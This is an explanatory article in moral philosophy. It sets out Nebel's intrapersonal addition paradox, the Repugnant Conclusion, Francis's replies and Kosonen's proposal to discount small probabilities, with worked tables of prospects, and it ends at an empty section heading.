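# The intrapersonal addition paradox and Petra Kosonen's solution by discounting small probabilities

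## Nebel's paradox and its first stage, a gamble on one person's existence

The intrapersonal addition paradox is an argument in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. It starts from a choice about one possible child and ends with a claim about whole populations that many philosophers reject. Jacob Nebel (2019) set out the argument in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, published in *Ethics*. He called it a paradox rather than a proof because he could neither accept the conclusion nor comfortably give up any premise. Petra Kosonen (2021) proposed a solution in the same journal, in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*. Kosonen argues that the result about the single child does not lead to the one about populations, because very small probabilities should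 count as zero.

The unwelcome claim, known as the Repugnant Conclusion, is that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit (1984) discussed it under that name in *Reasons and Persons*. He started from at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life and imagined the alternative as drab, with very little happiness in each life. If only total happiness counts, enough of these drab lives will always be better, just as enough bottles with one drop of milk in each can hold more milk than a few full ones. Nebel calls a life barely worth living "mediocre".

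Classical utilitarians are committed to the Repugnant Conclusion because they rank populations by total well-being. But rejecting utilitarianism is not enough to avoid the conclusion, because premises that are not especially utilitarian also imply it.

### The mere addition paradox

The best-known route is Parfit's mere addition paradox, which Nebel restates with three populations. A life at well-being level 100 is very good, lives at 1 and 2 are mediocre, and a life at any positive level is worth living.

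| Population | 10 billion people | 9.99 trillion others | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | do not exist | 1 trillion | 100 |
| A+ | 111 | 1 | 11.1 trillion | 1.11 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 20 trillion | 2 |

A+ seems better than A. The original ten billion people gain 11 points each, and the only other change is that additional people with lives worth living exist in a distant corner of the universe. Z in turn seems better than A+, because the same people exist in both, the total and the average are higher in Z, and the gains go to the worse-off people, who are the vast majority. "Better than" is presumably transitive, so if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A, which is an instance of the Repugnant Conclusion.

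Parfit's version is more cautious. In it, A+ only adds extra people, the original people gain nothing, and Parfit claims only that A+ is not worse than A. Two things can each be "not worse" than the other without being equally good. For example, a novelist may be no worse a candidate for a prize than either of two poets, even though one poet is better than the other. So Parfit could conclude only that a larger, worse-off population is not worse than A. The 11-point gain in Nebel's version supports a stronger conclusion, because it gives a reason to call A+ better than A.

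Many philosophers resist one comparison or the other, and Nebel describes the debate as something of a stalemate. The new argument relies on principles about what is good for one person under uncertainty, and on principles that connect the good of individuals to the goodness of outcomes. It needs neither comparison as a premise.

### Sally

A prospect is an option with uncertain results. It assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, where a state is a fact the chooser can't influence. Leaving the umbrella at home is a prospect, with one outcome if it rains and another if it stays dry. One prospect is "better for" a person than another if a fully rational agent who cared only about that person's interests ought to prefer it. This is separate from whether the world as a whole goes better, which the argument considers only in its second stage.

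Suppose a couple want to conceive by injecting a single sperm into a single egg, and only one person, Sally, could come from that sperm and egg. Nebel gives them three options, reusing the letters from the populations. If they inject the sperm alone (Z), Sally will certainly have a mediocre life. They can add some material (A) that will either make her life wonderful or stop the egg from being fertilised. Or they can add a different material (A+) that guarantees her existence and makes her life either even more wonderful than in A, or mediocre and considerably worse than in Z.

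| Prospect | State 1 (probability p) | State 2 (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| A | a | no Sally |
| A+ | a+ | z− |
| Z | z | z |

The letters in the cells need not stand for numbers. It is enough that a+ is better than a, a is far better than z, z is better than z−, and a life at z− is still worth living.

A+ makes Sally better off than A does in the one state where she would have existed anyway, and it gives her a life worth living in the other state. According to the *Probable Addition Principle*, any prospect that meets those two conditions is better for the person. So A+ is better for Sally than A, whatever the value of p.

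The next comparison is between Z and A+, with p set at one in a googolplex, a number with more zeros than anyone could write down. Nebel pictures z− as a drab life with a fair amount of discomfort. Parents who chose A+ would almost certainly be accepting that discomfort for a chance too small to take seriously. The premise, *Minimal Prudence*, is that a certain mediocre life is better than a gamble with a tiny chance of a very good life and otherwise a worse mediocre one. This premise demands little. If a+ is 101, z is 2 and z− is 1, weighting each level by its probability makes A+ worth 1 + 100p, which is less than 2 whenever p is under one in a hundred. Minimal Prudence doesn't require such averaging, only that some probability be small enough for the certain life to be better. Nebel thinks the premise is beyond serious doubt, and so does Tomi Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments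 for the Repugnant Conclusion*, who is otherwise a critic of this stage of the argument.

If Z is better for Sally than A+, and A+ is better for her than A, then Z is better for her than A. That is the *Intrapersonal Repugnant Conclusion*: for any person, a certain mediocre life is better than a small enough chance of a wonderful life and otherwise never existing. (The name can mislead. Parfit also discussed an analogue within a single life, fifty superb years against an indefinitely long stretch of years barely worth living. Nobody's existence is at stake in that case.)

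Nebel does not find this conclusion repugnant, despite its name. It is a weak claim, requiring only that some probability be low enough, and to Nebel it seems neither obviously true nor obviously false. It does fit poorly with the common view that never existing cannot be worse for anyone. On that view, no possible result of Z is better for Sally than any possible result of A, while one possible result of A is better for her than every possible result of Z, so it is hard to see how Z could be the better prospect. But this difficulty is theoretical, and very different from the revulsion people feel at the population version.

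### Perfectionism and critical levels

An obvious way to resist the argument is to apply a reply to the mere addition paradox to Sally's case. Perfectionism, in Parfit's sense, is the view that a change is for the worse if it involves losing one of the best things in life, however large the net benefit to the people affected. Perfectionists can therefore deny that population Z is better than population A+. The counterpart for one person would be that a prospect is worse for her whenever it lowers her chance of the best things in life, so prospect Z is never better for Sally than prospect A+, however small p gets. Nebel plausibly calls this absurd. Anyone who followed this view would repeatedly accept near-certain losses in pursuit of tiny chances, and here they would be making that choice on a child's behalf.

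Critical-level theorists reject the other comparison. They hold that adding a person makes the world worse if her well-being falls below some fixed positive level, even if her life is worth living. Applied to Sally, this means that a life can be worth living and still be worse *for her* than never existing. Nebel doubts that this is coherent, because it is unclear in what sense a life's value is positive if the life is worse for someone than nothing. One answer defines zero without mentioning nonexistence, as the value that lives approach as their length approaches nothing. But a personal critical level above that zero has an odd implication for a person living exactly at the critical level. Shortening her life to almost nothing would be worse for her, but shortening it the rest of the way to nothing would then be better for her.

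### Existing and never existing

The critical-level reply at least challenges the right premise, Probable Addition, which Nebel regards as the least plausible step in the argument. To reject it, the critic has to deny that a mediocre life and nonexistence are comparable for Sally. If a mediocre life is better for her than never existing, then A+ is better for her than A in both states, and a prospect that is better for her in every state must be better for her. Ranking the two exactly level does not help, since a slightly better but still mediocre life would then rank above nonexistence, and the argument could start again from there.

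*Noncomparativism* is the view that existing cannot be better or worse for someone than never existing. Its best-known defence is a metaphysical argument that Nebel traces to John Broome. If existing were better for Sally, then never existing would have been worse for her. But if she had never existed, there would have been no Sally for it to be worse for. Parfit was willing to grant that causing someone to exist cannot be *better* for that person, but he defended the claim that it can be *good* for them.

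At first sight noncomparativists seem stuck with Probable Addition all the same. A+ is better for Sally in state 1, and in state 2, where the comparison is with nonexistence, it is no worse. A prospect that is better in some state and worse in none should surely be better. Nebel calls this rule statewise pseudodominance and shows that noncomparativists cannot accept it. Take three equally likely states and three new prospects:

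| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 5 | no Sally |
| G | no Sally | 10 | 5 |
| H | 5 | no Sally | 10 |

G is better than F in state 2. In each of the other two states, Sally is missing from either F or G, so a noncomparativist must count G as no worse there. The rule then implies that G is better for her than F. For the same reason, H is better than G because of state 3, and F is better than H because of state 1. These rankings form a cycle, so noncomparativists should drop the rule, and they then lose the most natural argument for Probable Addition.

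They still need an account of how to compare a possible person's prospects. The simplest is that one prospect can be better for a person than another only if she is certain to exist in both. The rationale is that a prospect's value is usually an average over its outcomes, and if nonexistence has no value for her (as opposed to a value of zero), there is no average to take. Nebel's counterexample is a pregnancy close to term. Sally has a 0.99 probability of existing, at level 100 under one option and −100 under the other, and a 0.01 probability of not existing under either. The first option is obviously better for her, despite the small chance that she will not exist.

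A looser restriction would require only that she exist in the same states under both options. That handles the pregnancy case. But suppose the bad option changes so that the 0.01 chance of nonexistence falls in a different state. Her chance of each welfare level stays the same, so it would be strange if this change made the two options incomparable.

Nebel turns the same reasoning against the metaphysical argument itself. In his example, a fair coin is tossed. Under one option, Sally has an excellent life if it lands heads and never exists otherwise. Under the other, she has a miserable life if it lands tails and never exists otherwise. However the coin lands, she exists under only one of the two options, so the metaphysical argument implies that the excellent option cannot be better for her. Yet choosing the miserable option would clearly be against her interests. The example assumes that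 rearranging outcomes among equally likely states makes no difference to a prospect's value for a person. A noncomparativist could reject this assumption, but would then have to say that nothing in Sally's own interests favours the excellent option. Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, also reject the metaphysical argument, because they think it would imply that no world is better than any other for anyone.

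### Counting only the chances in which she exists

None of this shows that existing *is* better than never existing, and noncomparativists have another option that Nebel takes more seriously. They can value each prospect by the person's average well-being across only the possibilities in which she exists. The economist John Harsanyi argued for this rule in correspondence in 1977, on the ground that only people who exist have levels of well-being. On this conditional-on-existence view, A is worth a to Sally, however unlikely she is to exist, while the value of A+ approaches z− as p shrinks. A+ can then be worse for her than A, so Probable Addition is false.

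The view fails badly for miserable lives. Suppose one prospect gives a person a one-in-ten chance of existing at −100, and otherwise no existence, while another guarantees existence at either −110 (probability 0.1) or −98 (probability 0.9). The conditional averages are −100 and −99.2, so the view ranks guaranteed misery as the better prospect. Defenders could restrict the view to prospects whose average is not negative, but they would need a reason to treat good and bad lives so differently.

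Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, develops a possible reason, which he calls asymmetric comparativism. On this view, a bad life is worse for a person than never existing, but a good life is not better than never existing; the two are incommensurable. Nebel explains this through conditional goods, which are worth wanting for someone only if some condition holds. For example, if a person has a desire, satisfying it may be better for her than frustrating it, but it does not follow that having and satisfying the desire is better for her than never having had it.

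Even in its restricted form the view has a problem that involves only lives worth living. Take two possible people, Ivy and Jo, and four equally likely states:

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Each person's average if she exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | Ivy 19 | Jo 19 | Ivy 1 | Jo 1 | 10 |
| L | Ivy 20 | Jo 20 | both 2 | both 2 | 8 |

On the conditional-on-existence view, K is better for Ivy and better for Jo. But in every state, whoever exists under K would have been better off under L. Nebel shows that the view, together with the principles of the argument's second stage, also implies that L has the better outcome in every state. One of those principles is Weak Pareto for Equal Risk, which is roughly the principle that if everyone faces the same chances, what is better for everyone is better overall. Defenders of the view could avoid the conflict by giving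 up that principle, but then they would have had no need to reject Probable Addition, because they could have accepted the result about Sally and refused to extend it to populations.

### A second argument for Probable Addition, and Francis's reply

Nebel also gives a positive argument that does not use pseudodominance. It supports a slightly weaker form of Probable Addition, which is still strong enough to produce the paradox. In the table below, p and q are new probabilities, d is a gain in well-being, b is the level of a slightly bad life, and y is the level of any life worth living.

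| State | Probability | Under A | Under A′ | Under A+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 − p)(1 − q) | a | a + d | a + d |
| 2 | p(1 − q) | a | b | a + d |
| 3 | q | no Sally | no Sally | y |

If we ignore state 3, A′ offers Sally a very likely gain at some risk of a slightly bad life, and the gamble is worth taking if the risk is small enough. Including state 3 should not change this, since A and A′ have the same result there, so A′ is better for her than A. If we instead ignore state 1, A+ guarantees her a life worth living, whereas under A′ her life is bad if she exists at all, so A+ is better for her than A′. Including state 1 should not change this either, since A′ and A+ have the same result there. It follows that A+ is better for her than A, however likely state 3 is and however modest y is.

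Francis points out that bringing the missing states back relies on a version of the Sure Thing Principle, on which a comparison of two prospects can ignore any state in which they yield the same outcome. Noncomparativists who accept that principle have to reject Probable Addition outright. The argument uses two equally likely states. Prospect P gives Sally a good life in the first state and no life in the second. Q gives her a better life in the first and the good life from P in the second, and R is Q with the two lives swapped. Q is better for her than P by Probable Addition. R is just as good for her as Q, since the states are equally likely, so R is better than P. But P and R give her the same life in the first state. If we ignore that state, it follows that being certain to have a good life is better for her than being certain not to exist, which noncomparativists deny.

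They also have some reason to doubt the principle when a person's existence is uncertain. Any prospect is as good for a person as itself, so P is as good for Sally as P. If we apply the principle to this comparison and ignore the state in which Sally exists, it follows that certain nonexistence is exactly as good for her as itself. Francis notes that a noncomparativist may not accept even this.

Without the principle, Nebel's second argument is much less persuasive, as Francis illustrates with years of good life. Under A′, Sally gets 101 years with probability 0.01, a life at −1 with probability 0.00001, and otherwise never exists. Under A+, she gets 101 years in both of those states and one year in the remaining state, which has probability 0.98999. Averaged over every possibility, with nonexistence counted as zero, A+ gives her about 2 years and A′ about 1. Averaged over only the possibilities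 in which she exists, A′ gives her about 101 years and A+ about 2. Someone who did not already think that extra chances of existence are good for Sally could reasonably hesitate to call A+ better.

Noncomparativists could keep the Sure Thing Principle for pairs of prospects in which the person exists in the same states, which would preserve the verdict about the pregnancy. The restricted principle would still apply to A and A′, but it would block the second argument because it would not apply to A′ and A+. Noncomparativists would still need to defend the restriction against the coin case, where Sally's interests seem to favour one option although she does not exist under both options in any state.

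Francis's reply does not help someone who believes that a good life is better for a person than never existing, because that belief directly implies Probable Addition. For everyone else, Francis thinks Probable Addition is a weak basis for the paradox. But Francis does not think rejecting it is enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because a more modest premise about good and bad prospects can replace it when the argument turns to whole populations.

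## From one person to whole populations

The conclusion about Sally concerns only what is good for her. To reach a conclusion about populations, Nebel uses four premises that link what is good for each possible person to what is good overall. He finds this stage of the argument far more compelling than the first, so he suspects that any solution lies in the first.

### Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan

To keep the numbers small, Nebel sets p at one in three. He supposes that a certain mediocre life, at level z, is better for a person than a one-in-three chance of a wonderful life, at level a, and otherwise never existing. That is far too high a probability to be believable, but the steps are the same for any p. The aim is to show that a world containing only Bob, Cat and Dan, all at z, is better than a world containing only Ann, at a. The argument compares three prospects over three equally likely states:

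| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ann at a | Ann at a | Ann at a |
| Lottery | Bob at a | Cat at a | Dan at a |
| Z | Bob, Cat and Dan at z | Bob, Cat and Dan at z | Bob, Cat and Dan at z |

The *Same-Number Equality Claim* holds that two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same number of people, all at the same level of well-being. A world with one wonderful life is therefore equally good whether that life is Ann's, Bob's, Cat's or Dan's. Nobody is likely to say that Ann's world is better than Bob's, but it would be if her life went slightly better than his. This suggests that the two worlds are equally good rather than incommensurable, since a small improvement to one of two incommensurable outcomes need not make it better than the other. The claim applies only when everyone is equally well off, so it does not address conflicts between people who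 already exist and people who might exist.

For the next premise, a prospect is *egalitarian* if everyone who exists in a given outcome is equally well off in that outcome, and everyone who might exist under the prospect has the same probability of existing, at the same levels of well-being. All three prospects in the table are egalitarian. This includes the Lottery, even though Ann is absent from it, because the second condition applies only to people who might exist under the prospect.

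*Stochastic Indifference for Equal Risk* holds that two egalitarian prospects are equally good if all their possible outcomes are equally good. A and the Lottery each guarantee exactly one wonderful life, so they are equally good. As Nebel points out, the argument only needs the Lottery to be at least as good as A, so it still works if A is unfair because it gives Bob, Cat and Dan no chance of existing. That unfairness would at most make the Lottery better than A.

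The Lottery gives Bob, Cat and Dan each a one-in-three chance of a wonderful life, while Z guarantees each of them a mediocre life. By the starting assumption, Z is better for each of them. *Weak Pareto for Equal Risk* holds that if one egalitarian prospect is better than another for each person who might exist in either, it is better overall. So Z is better than the Lottery, and therefore better than A.

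The last premise, *Certainty Equivalence*, is that of two prospects without risk, the better one has the better outcome. This turns the ranking of prospects into a ranking of outcomes, so three mediocre lives are better than one wonderful life. Nebel reports that an associate editor of *Ethics* denied that claims about prospects could ever support conclusions about outcomes. Nebel replies that it would be repugnant enough to conclude that the *prospect* Z is better than the *prospect* A.

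The same method works for any number k of wonderful lives and any p that satisfies the Intrapersonal Repugnant Conclusion. There are n possible people, where n is at least k/p. The lottery picks k of them to live wonderful lives, with every group of k equally likely, and the others never exist. Each person therefore has a k/n chance of existing, which is no greater than p. A guaranteed mediocre life is then better for each person than the lottery, and the rest of the argument follows from the four premises.

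Suppose p is one in a million and k is 10 billion, the size of Parfit's original population. Then n is 10 quadrillion. Each of the n people has a one-in-a-million chance of a wonderful life under the lottery, so a world where they all have mediocre lives is better than one with 10 billion wonderful lives.

### The case for Weak Pareto

Weak Pareto avoids a familiar objection because it is restricted to egalitarian prospects. A gamble can look good for each person beforehand and still be certain to leave somebody badly off compared with the rest, and many philosophers think this inequality counts against it. Nebel takes the principle from Marc Fleurbaey, who proposed it for fixed populations, and extends it to people who might not exist. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) defends criteria for risky social choices that give weight to equality in the final outcome, but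 judge prospects by individuals' chances when the risk creates no inequality.

Nebel also argues for the principle by induction, which means proving a claim for one person and then showing that it still holds each time another person is added.

The base case compares two prospects, X and Y, in which only one person might exist. If X is better for her than Y, we ought to prefer X for her sake. Nobody else's interests could count against X, so we ought to prefer it from an impartial point of view too. Weak Pareto therefore holds in this case.

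Now suppose that the principle holds for egalitarian prospects with n possible people. Add one more possible person to both X and Y in a way that keeps them egalitarian, and suppose that X is better for her as well. X would be better overall if she were the only possible person, and it would also be better overall without her if it is better for the other n people. So if X fails to be better once she joins them, the reason must lie in some relation between her and the others. The obvious candidate is inequality, but egalitarian prospects carry no risk that someone ends up worse off than others through no fault of her own. Nebel cannot see what else could make the step fail. If nothing does, the principle holds for two people, then for three, and so on for any number.

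Nebel does not regard this as decisive. Someone who is sure that the Repugnant Conclusion is false and that the claim about Sally is true might find giving up Weak Pareto the least bad option, though it still seems quite bad to him. The induction also depends on the assumption that inequality is the only relation between people that could matter here.

The argument depends heavily on that assumption, because an opponent gains little by rejecting the other three premises. Francis points out that someone who rejected all three would still have to accept that Z is better than the Lottery. In the large example, the Lottery is certain to produce 10 billion wonderful lives, and the only uncertainty is whose lives they will be. Ranking 10 quadrillion mediocre lives above that is about as repugnant as the Repugnant Conclusion.

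Other work suggests that principles of this kind have strong consequences. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) combines a weak dominance principle for states of the world with another for individuals. Together they imply a general form of total utilitarianism for risky prospects, even without the assumption that people or societies should maximise expected utility. According to Anteriority, a principle related to Weak Pareto, two prospects are equally good overall if they offer every possible person the same chances. Goodsell (2020) shows in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* that Anteriority conflicts with central principles about the value of outcomes. Both results are reasons to argue for the step from individuals to populations rather than assume it, though neither refutes Weak Pareto, which covers only egalitarian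 prospects.

### Reaching the conclusion without Probable Addition

Someone who keeps Weak Pareto but rejects the Probable Addition Principle, the weakest premise about Sally, still has to deal with Francis's replacement for it, the *Conditional Value Principle*. This principle applies to two prospects that each give a person some chance of existing. If she exists, her life is certain to be good under the first prospect and certain to be bad under the second. According to the principle, the first is better for her, whatever the two chances of existing are.

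This principle is much harder to deny than Probable Addition. The first prospect seems good for her and the second bad for her, and something good for a person is better for her than something bad. Noncomparativists can still say this if they agree with Parfit that a life can be good for a person without being better for her than nonexistence. Those who disagree with Parfit may still find the principle itself plausible. Francis sees little reason to rule out only comparisons between different chances of existence. An opponent could refuse to compare any prospects in which the person might not exist. Francis finds this broader position neither especially plausible nor obviously wrong, and he makes his conclusions conditional on its being false.

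The next step is to extend this principle from one person to populations. To compare two good lives with three bad ones, suppose there are six possible people, divided first into three pairs and then into two trios. The first prospect gives good lives to a randomly chosen pair, and the second gives bad lives to a randomly chosen trio. Each of the six has a one-in-three chance of a good life under the first prospect and a one-in-two chance of a bad life under the second, so the first is better for each of them. Weak Pareto then implies that it is better overall, and the other bridge premises imply that two good lives are better than three bad ones. The same construction works for any numbers. Francis calls the result the *Absolute Value Principle*: any population of good lives, all at one level, is better than any population of bad lives, all at one level.

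He also strengthens two of Nebel's premises. Minimal Prudence becomes *Prudence*, under which a gain in well-being is worth the risk of a loss if the loss is improbable enough compared with the gain. This applies even if the person might not exist, as long as she exists in the same states under both prospects. Stochastic Indifference becomes *Statewise Dominance for Equal Risk*, under which one egalitarian prospect is better than another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in some.

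The argument then moves through six prospects. Suppose for illustration that a risk of about one in a hundred is small enough for Prudence. The example has 10,000 separate groups of possible people, each as large as the original wonderful population, 10,000 common states with a total probability of 99%, and 10,000 rare states with a total probability of 1%. As before, a+ is slightly better than a, z− is slightly worse than z, and b is the level of a slightly bad life.

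| Prospect | In the common states | In the rare states |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | group 1 at a | group 1 at a |
| R2 | a different group in each state, at a | a different group in each state, at a |
| R3 | a different group in each state, at a+ | a different group in each state, at b |
| R4 | a different group in each state, at a+ | all 10,000 groups at z− |
| R5 | a different group in each state, at b | all 10,000 groups at z |
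| R6 | all 10,000 groups at z | all 10,000 groups at z |

R1 and R2 are equally good, since they differ only in who gets the wonderful lives. R3 is better than R2 for each person, because if she exists she has a 99% chance of a gain and a 1% chance of a slightly bad life. By Weak Pareto, R3 is better overall. In the rare states, R4 improves on R3 by replacing bad lives with mediocre but good ones.

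The move from R4 to R5 is surprising because R4 will almost certainly produce a population of wonderful lives and R5 one of slightly bad lives, yet R5 is better for each person. Only one group exists in each common state, so any given person has a chance of about one in 10,000 of living in one. Everyone exists in the rare states, so her chance of living in one of those is one in a hundred. For her, the improvement from z− to z is about a hundred times as likely as the drop from a+ to b. R5 is therefore prudentially better for her, and by Weak Pareto it is better overall. R6 then improves on R5 by replacing the bad lives in the common states with mediocre ones.

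By transitivity, R6 is better than R1, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument never compares existence with nonexistence for anyone. An opponent of the Repugnant Conclusion has good reason to examine closely the step to R5, where Weak Pareto favours a prospect that will almost certainly turn out far worse than the alternative. R5 is better for each person because so many more people exist in the rare states.

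### A repugnant result without transitivity

Some philosophers reject arguments of this kind by denying that "better than" is transitive. Francis's second case needs only one comparison. For example, it could involve 999 groups of 10 billion possible people, or 9.99 trillion in all, and a thousand equally likely states.

| Prospect | In each of states 1 to 999 | In state 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | a different group of 10 billion at a | all 9.99 trillion at z− |
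| M2 | the same group as under M1, at z | all 9.99 trillion at a |

Under both prospects, each person exists in only two states, her own group's state and the last one. M1 gives her level a in her group's state and z− in the last, while M2 gives her z in her group's state and a in the last. Her chance of a wonderful life is the same under both, but her other possible life is slightly better under M2. Francis's only premise about individuals is *Stochastic Dominance for Personal Prospects*. If a person exists in the same states under two prospects, and one gives her at least as good a chance of reaching each level of well-being and a better chance of reaching some level, then it is better for her. So M2 is better for everyone, and by Weak Pareto it is better overall.

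But M1 has a 99.9% chance of producing 10 billion wonderful lives, while M2 has the same chance of producing 10 billion mediocre ones. M2 does better only in the last state. Francis argues that the last state can outweigh the other 999 only because it contains so many more people, and that opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion deny that the number of people alone can matter that much.

That last claim doesn't follow for one kind of opponent. Suppose someone thinks that no number of mediocre lives can match a single wonderful one, but that each additional wonderful life is as valuable as the last. Both prospects have the same expected number of wonderful lives, 9.99 billion, and M2 has the better mediocre lives, so this person could rank M2 first without accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. The case is stronger against people who think that 10 billion wonderful lives are already most of what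 matters, and that a near-certainty of them is worth more than a small chance of a thousand times as many. But the first kind of opponent still has to find a fault in the argument from R1 to R6.

### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians reject Weak Pareto for reasons unconnected with the Repugnant Conclusion. They hold that a given improvement in someone's well-being matters more the worse off she is. The usual *ex post* version weights people's final levels of well-being and then averages over the possible outcomes. Suppose the weighted value of a life is the square root of its level, and one person can have either a certain life at 49 or an even chance of 4 or 100. The gamble has the higher average, 52, so it may well be better for her. But after weighting, the certain life is worth 7 and the gamble only 6. *Ex post* prioritarians would therefore choose the certain life, contrary to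 the base case of Nebel's induction.

Critics see this as a defect in prioritarianism. Ord's *A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism* (2015) shows that the view can recommend an act that increases inequality, lowers total well-being and worsens everyone's prospects. An *ex ante* version avoids the clash by applying the weighting to each person's expected well-being instead. But Johan Gustafsson notes that extending this version to people who might never exist requires comparing existence with nonexistence, which is controversial.

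Prioritarianism is also less useful against Nebel's argument than it first appears, because, as Nebel observes, the argument needs only a weaker Pareto principle. This principle favours an egalitarian prospect that is better for everyone only if the prospect also carries no risk. Z carries no risk, and a prioritarian who prefers the certain life at 49 has no evident reason to reject a principle that favours only riskless prospects. Francis's arguments do need the stronger principle, since R3, R5 and M2 are all risky. Although prioritarianism gives a reason to doubt Weak Pareto, it does not by itself avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. A prioritarian who adds up the weighted value of every life will accept that conclusion, because enough mediocre lives with a small positive value will exceed any total.

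### Value that is not value for anyone

Nebel ends his article with a different suggestion, meant to explain why people find the claim about populations repugnant but not the claim about Sally. Perhaps we care about loving relationships, creative work and sophisticated pleasures mainly as *impersonal goods*, things that make the world better apart from how good they are for the people who enjoy them. We may be willing, for Sally's sake, to give up a tiny chance that her life will contain them, but not to accept a world without them. The Lottery guarantees that they will exist and Z guarantees that they won't, so we can believe that Z is better for everyone and still deny that it is better. On this account, the repugnance arises at the step where the argument uses Weak Pareto to infer that Z is better because it is better for everyone.

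The impersonal account makes Nebel uncomfortable. Critics often accuse classical utilitarians of treating people as mere containers of well-being, and they take the Repugnant Conclusion to illustrate the fault. But if the impersonal account is right, the people who reject the conclusion are the ones who treat others as containers, because they value what wonderful lives contain above the interests of those who live them. Nebel finds that attitude morally perverse. A utilitarian, by contrast, could accept the Repugnant Conclusion out of concern for each possible person.

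Francis thinks that if the Repugnant Conclusion is false, we should conclude that there is impersonal value. He adds that the moral value of a life might depend on which other lives exist. For example, the difference between nobody and 10 billion excellent lives might matter more than the difference between 10 billion and 20 billion. This would answer Nebel's challenge to the inductive step, because it is a relation between an additional person and the others that doesn't involve inequality. It would also explain how an option could be better for each person yet worse overall. The drawback is that a person's good would count for less because other people are already well off.

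Francis leans towards keeping Weak Pareto and accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, although he regards rejecting Weak Pareto as a serious option and counts Kosonen's appeal to small probabilities among the possible grounds for it. His main reason is that accepting the conclusion deals with every argument for it at once, whereas someone who rejects Weak Pareto still has to answer the arguments that compare populations directly, such as the mere addition paradox. This reason will carry little weight with anyone who already rejects a premise of those other arguments, and for whom Weak Pareto may be the only premise left to give up.

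## How Kosonen blocks the argument by ignoring small probabilities

We can accept the conclusion about Sally and avoid the one about populations by rejecting Weak Pareto for Equal Risk. Kosonen defends this solution in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, a revised version of which appears in the Oxford thesis *Tiny probabilities of vast value* (2022). The reason for rejecting the principle comes from decision theory. If one person's chance of an excellent life is small enough, we should ignore it when we ask what is good for her. But if many people each have such a chance, the chance that at least one of them gets an excellent life may be too large to ignore. A prospect can then be better for every person and still be worse overall.

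### The St. Petersburg game

*Probability Discounting* is the view that we should treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. It is much older than the debate about the Repugnant Conclusion, and people usually motivate it with the St. Petersburg game. In this game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if the first heads comes on the first flip, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 if it comes on the third, and so on. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, which here is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on without end. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, someone who maximises expected value should therefore pay any finite fee to play once, although the chance of winning more than $4 is only one in four.

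The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version of the St. Petersburg game, using a die, in 1713. The next year he proposed that "the cases which have a very small probability must be neglected", however much they might pay. Gabriel Cramer, who simplified the game to coin flips with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, thought people were reluctant to play because more money brings hardly any more pleasure beyond a certain fortune. Bernoulli answered that a sensible person refuses to pay even 20 coins because he regards losing as practically certain. If we ignore every chance of one in 32 or less, Cramer's game is worth two coins. In 1732 Bernoulli counted the chance of exactly one in 32 and arrived at two and a half. He had already admitted that nobody can say exactly where a chance becomes small enough to ignore. His letters are available in English in *Correspondence of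 Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013).

Cramer's explanation may work for money, but the paradox returns if the prizes are things that do not become less valuable as one gets more of them, such as (perhaps) extra days of life. Monton (2019) concludes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should count very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. He rejects the main alternative, an upper limit on utility, because the well-being of additional people matters however many people already exist. Merely giving small probabilities less weight is not enough either, since larger prizes can always make up for the reduction.

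Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, defends the weaker view that rationality permits us to ignore very improbable outcomes but does not require it. Smith argues that decision-making cannot demand infinite precision, so a rule for ignoring outcomes of probability zero must allow some tolerance around zero. Kosonen's solution seems to need the stronger view that rationality requires us to ignore very improbable outcomes. In Nebel's sense, Z is better for Sally only if an agent who cares solely about her *ought* to prefer it. If ignoring the small chance were optional, a perfectionist could count it and rationally prefer the gamble on her behalf.

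One might object that a rule about how to choose cannot show which populations are better. Kosonen replies that Nebel's argument would then fail too, because it draws a conclusion about outcomes from claims about the value of prospects.

### Sally's case without the small chance

Suppose again that state 1, in which Sally would have an excellent life under A or A+, has a probability of one in a googolplex. If we ignore it, A+ gives her a life at z− and Z gives her a life at z, so Z is better for her. Probability Discounting therefore supports Minimal Prudence. It also helps perfectionists answer Nebel's charge that their view becomes "absurdly reckless" when applied to one person's prospects, because perfectionists who ignore small probabilities will not pursue arbitrarily small chances of the best things in life. Kosonen grants the Probable Addition Principle for the sake of argument, and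 the Intrapersonal Repugnant Conclusion follows.

Kosonen notes a complication in a footnote to the thesis. If we ignore state 1, only nonexistence is left for Sally in A, while A+ still gives her a life at z−. We then have to compare a mediocre life with nonexistence, and Kosonen concludes that we cannot use Probable Addition for that. Someone who thinks that a life worth living is better for a person than nonexistence can still reach the conclusion about Sally, and more directly, because she has such a life in Z and does not exist in A. Noncomparativists cannot reach it this way, so those who ignore small probabilities may escape Nebel's argument at its first stage. They would still have to answer Francis's argument, which does not use Probable Addition.

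### A small chance of one excellent life

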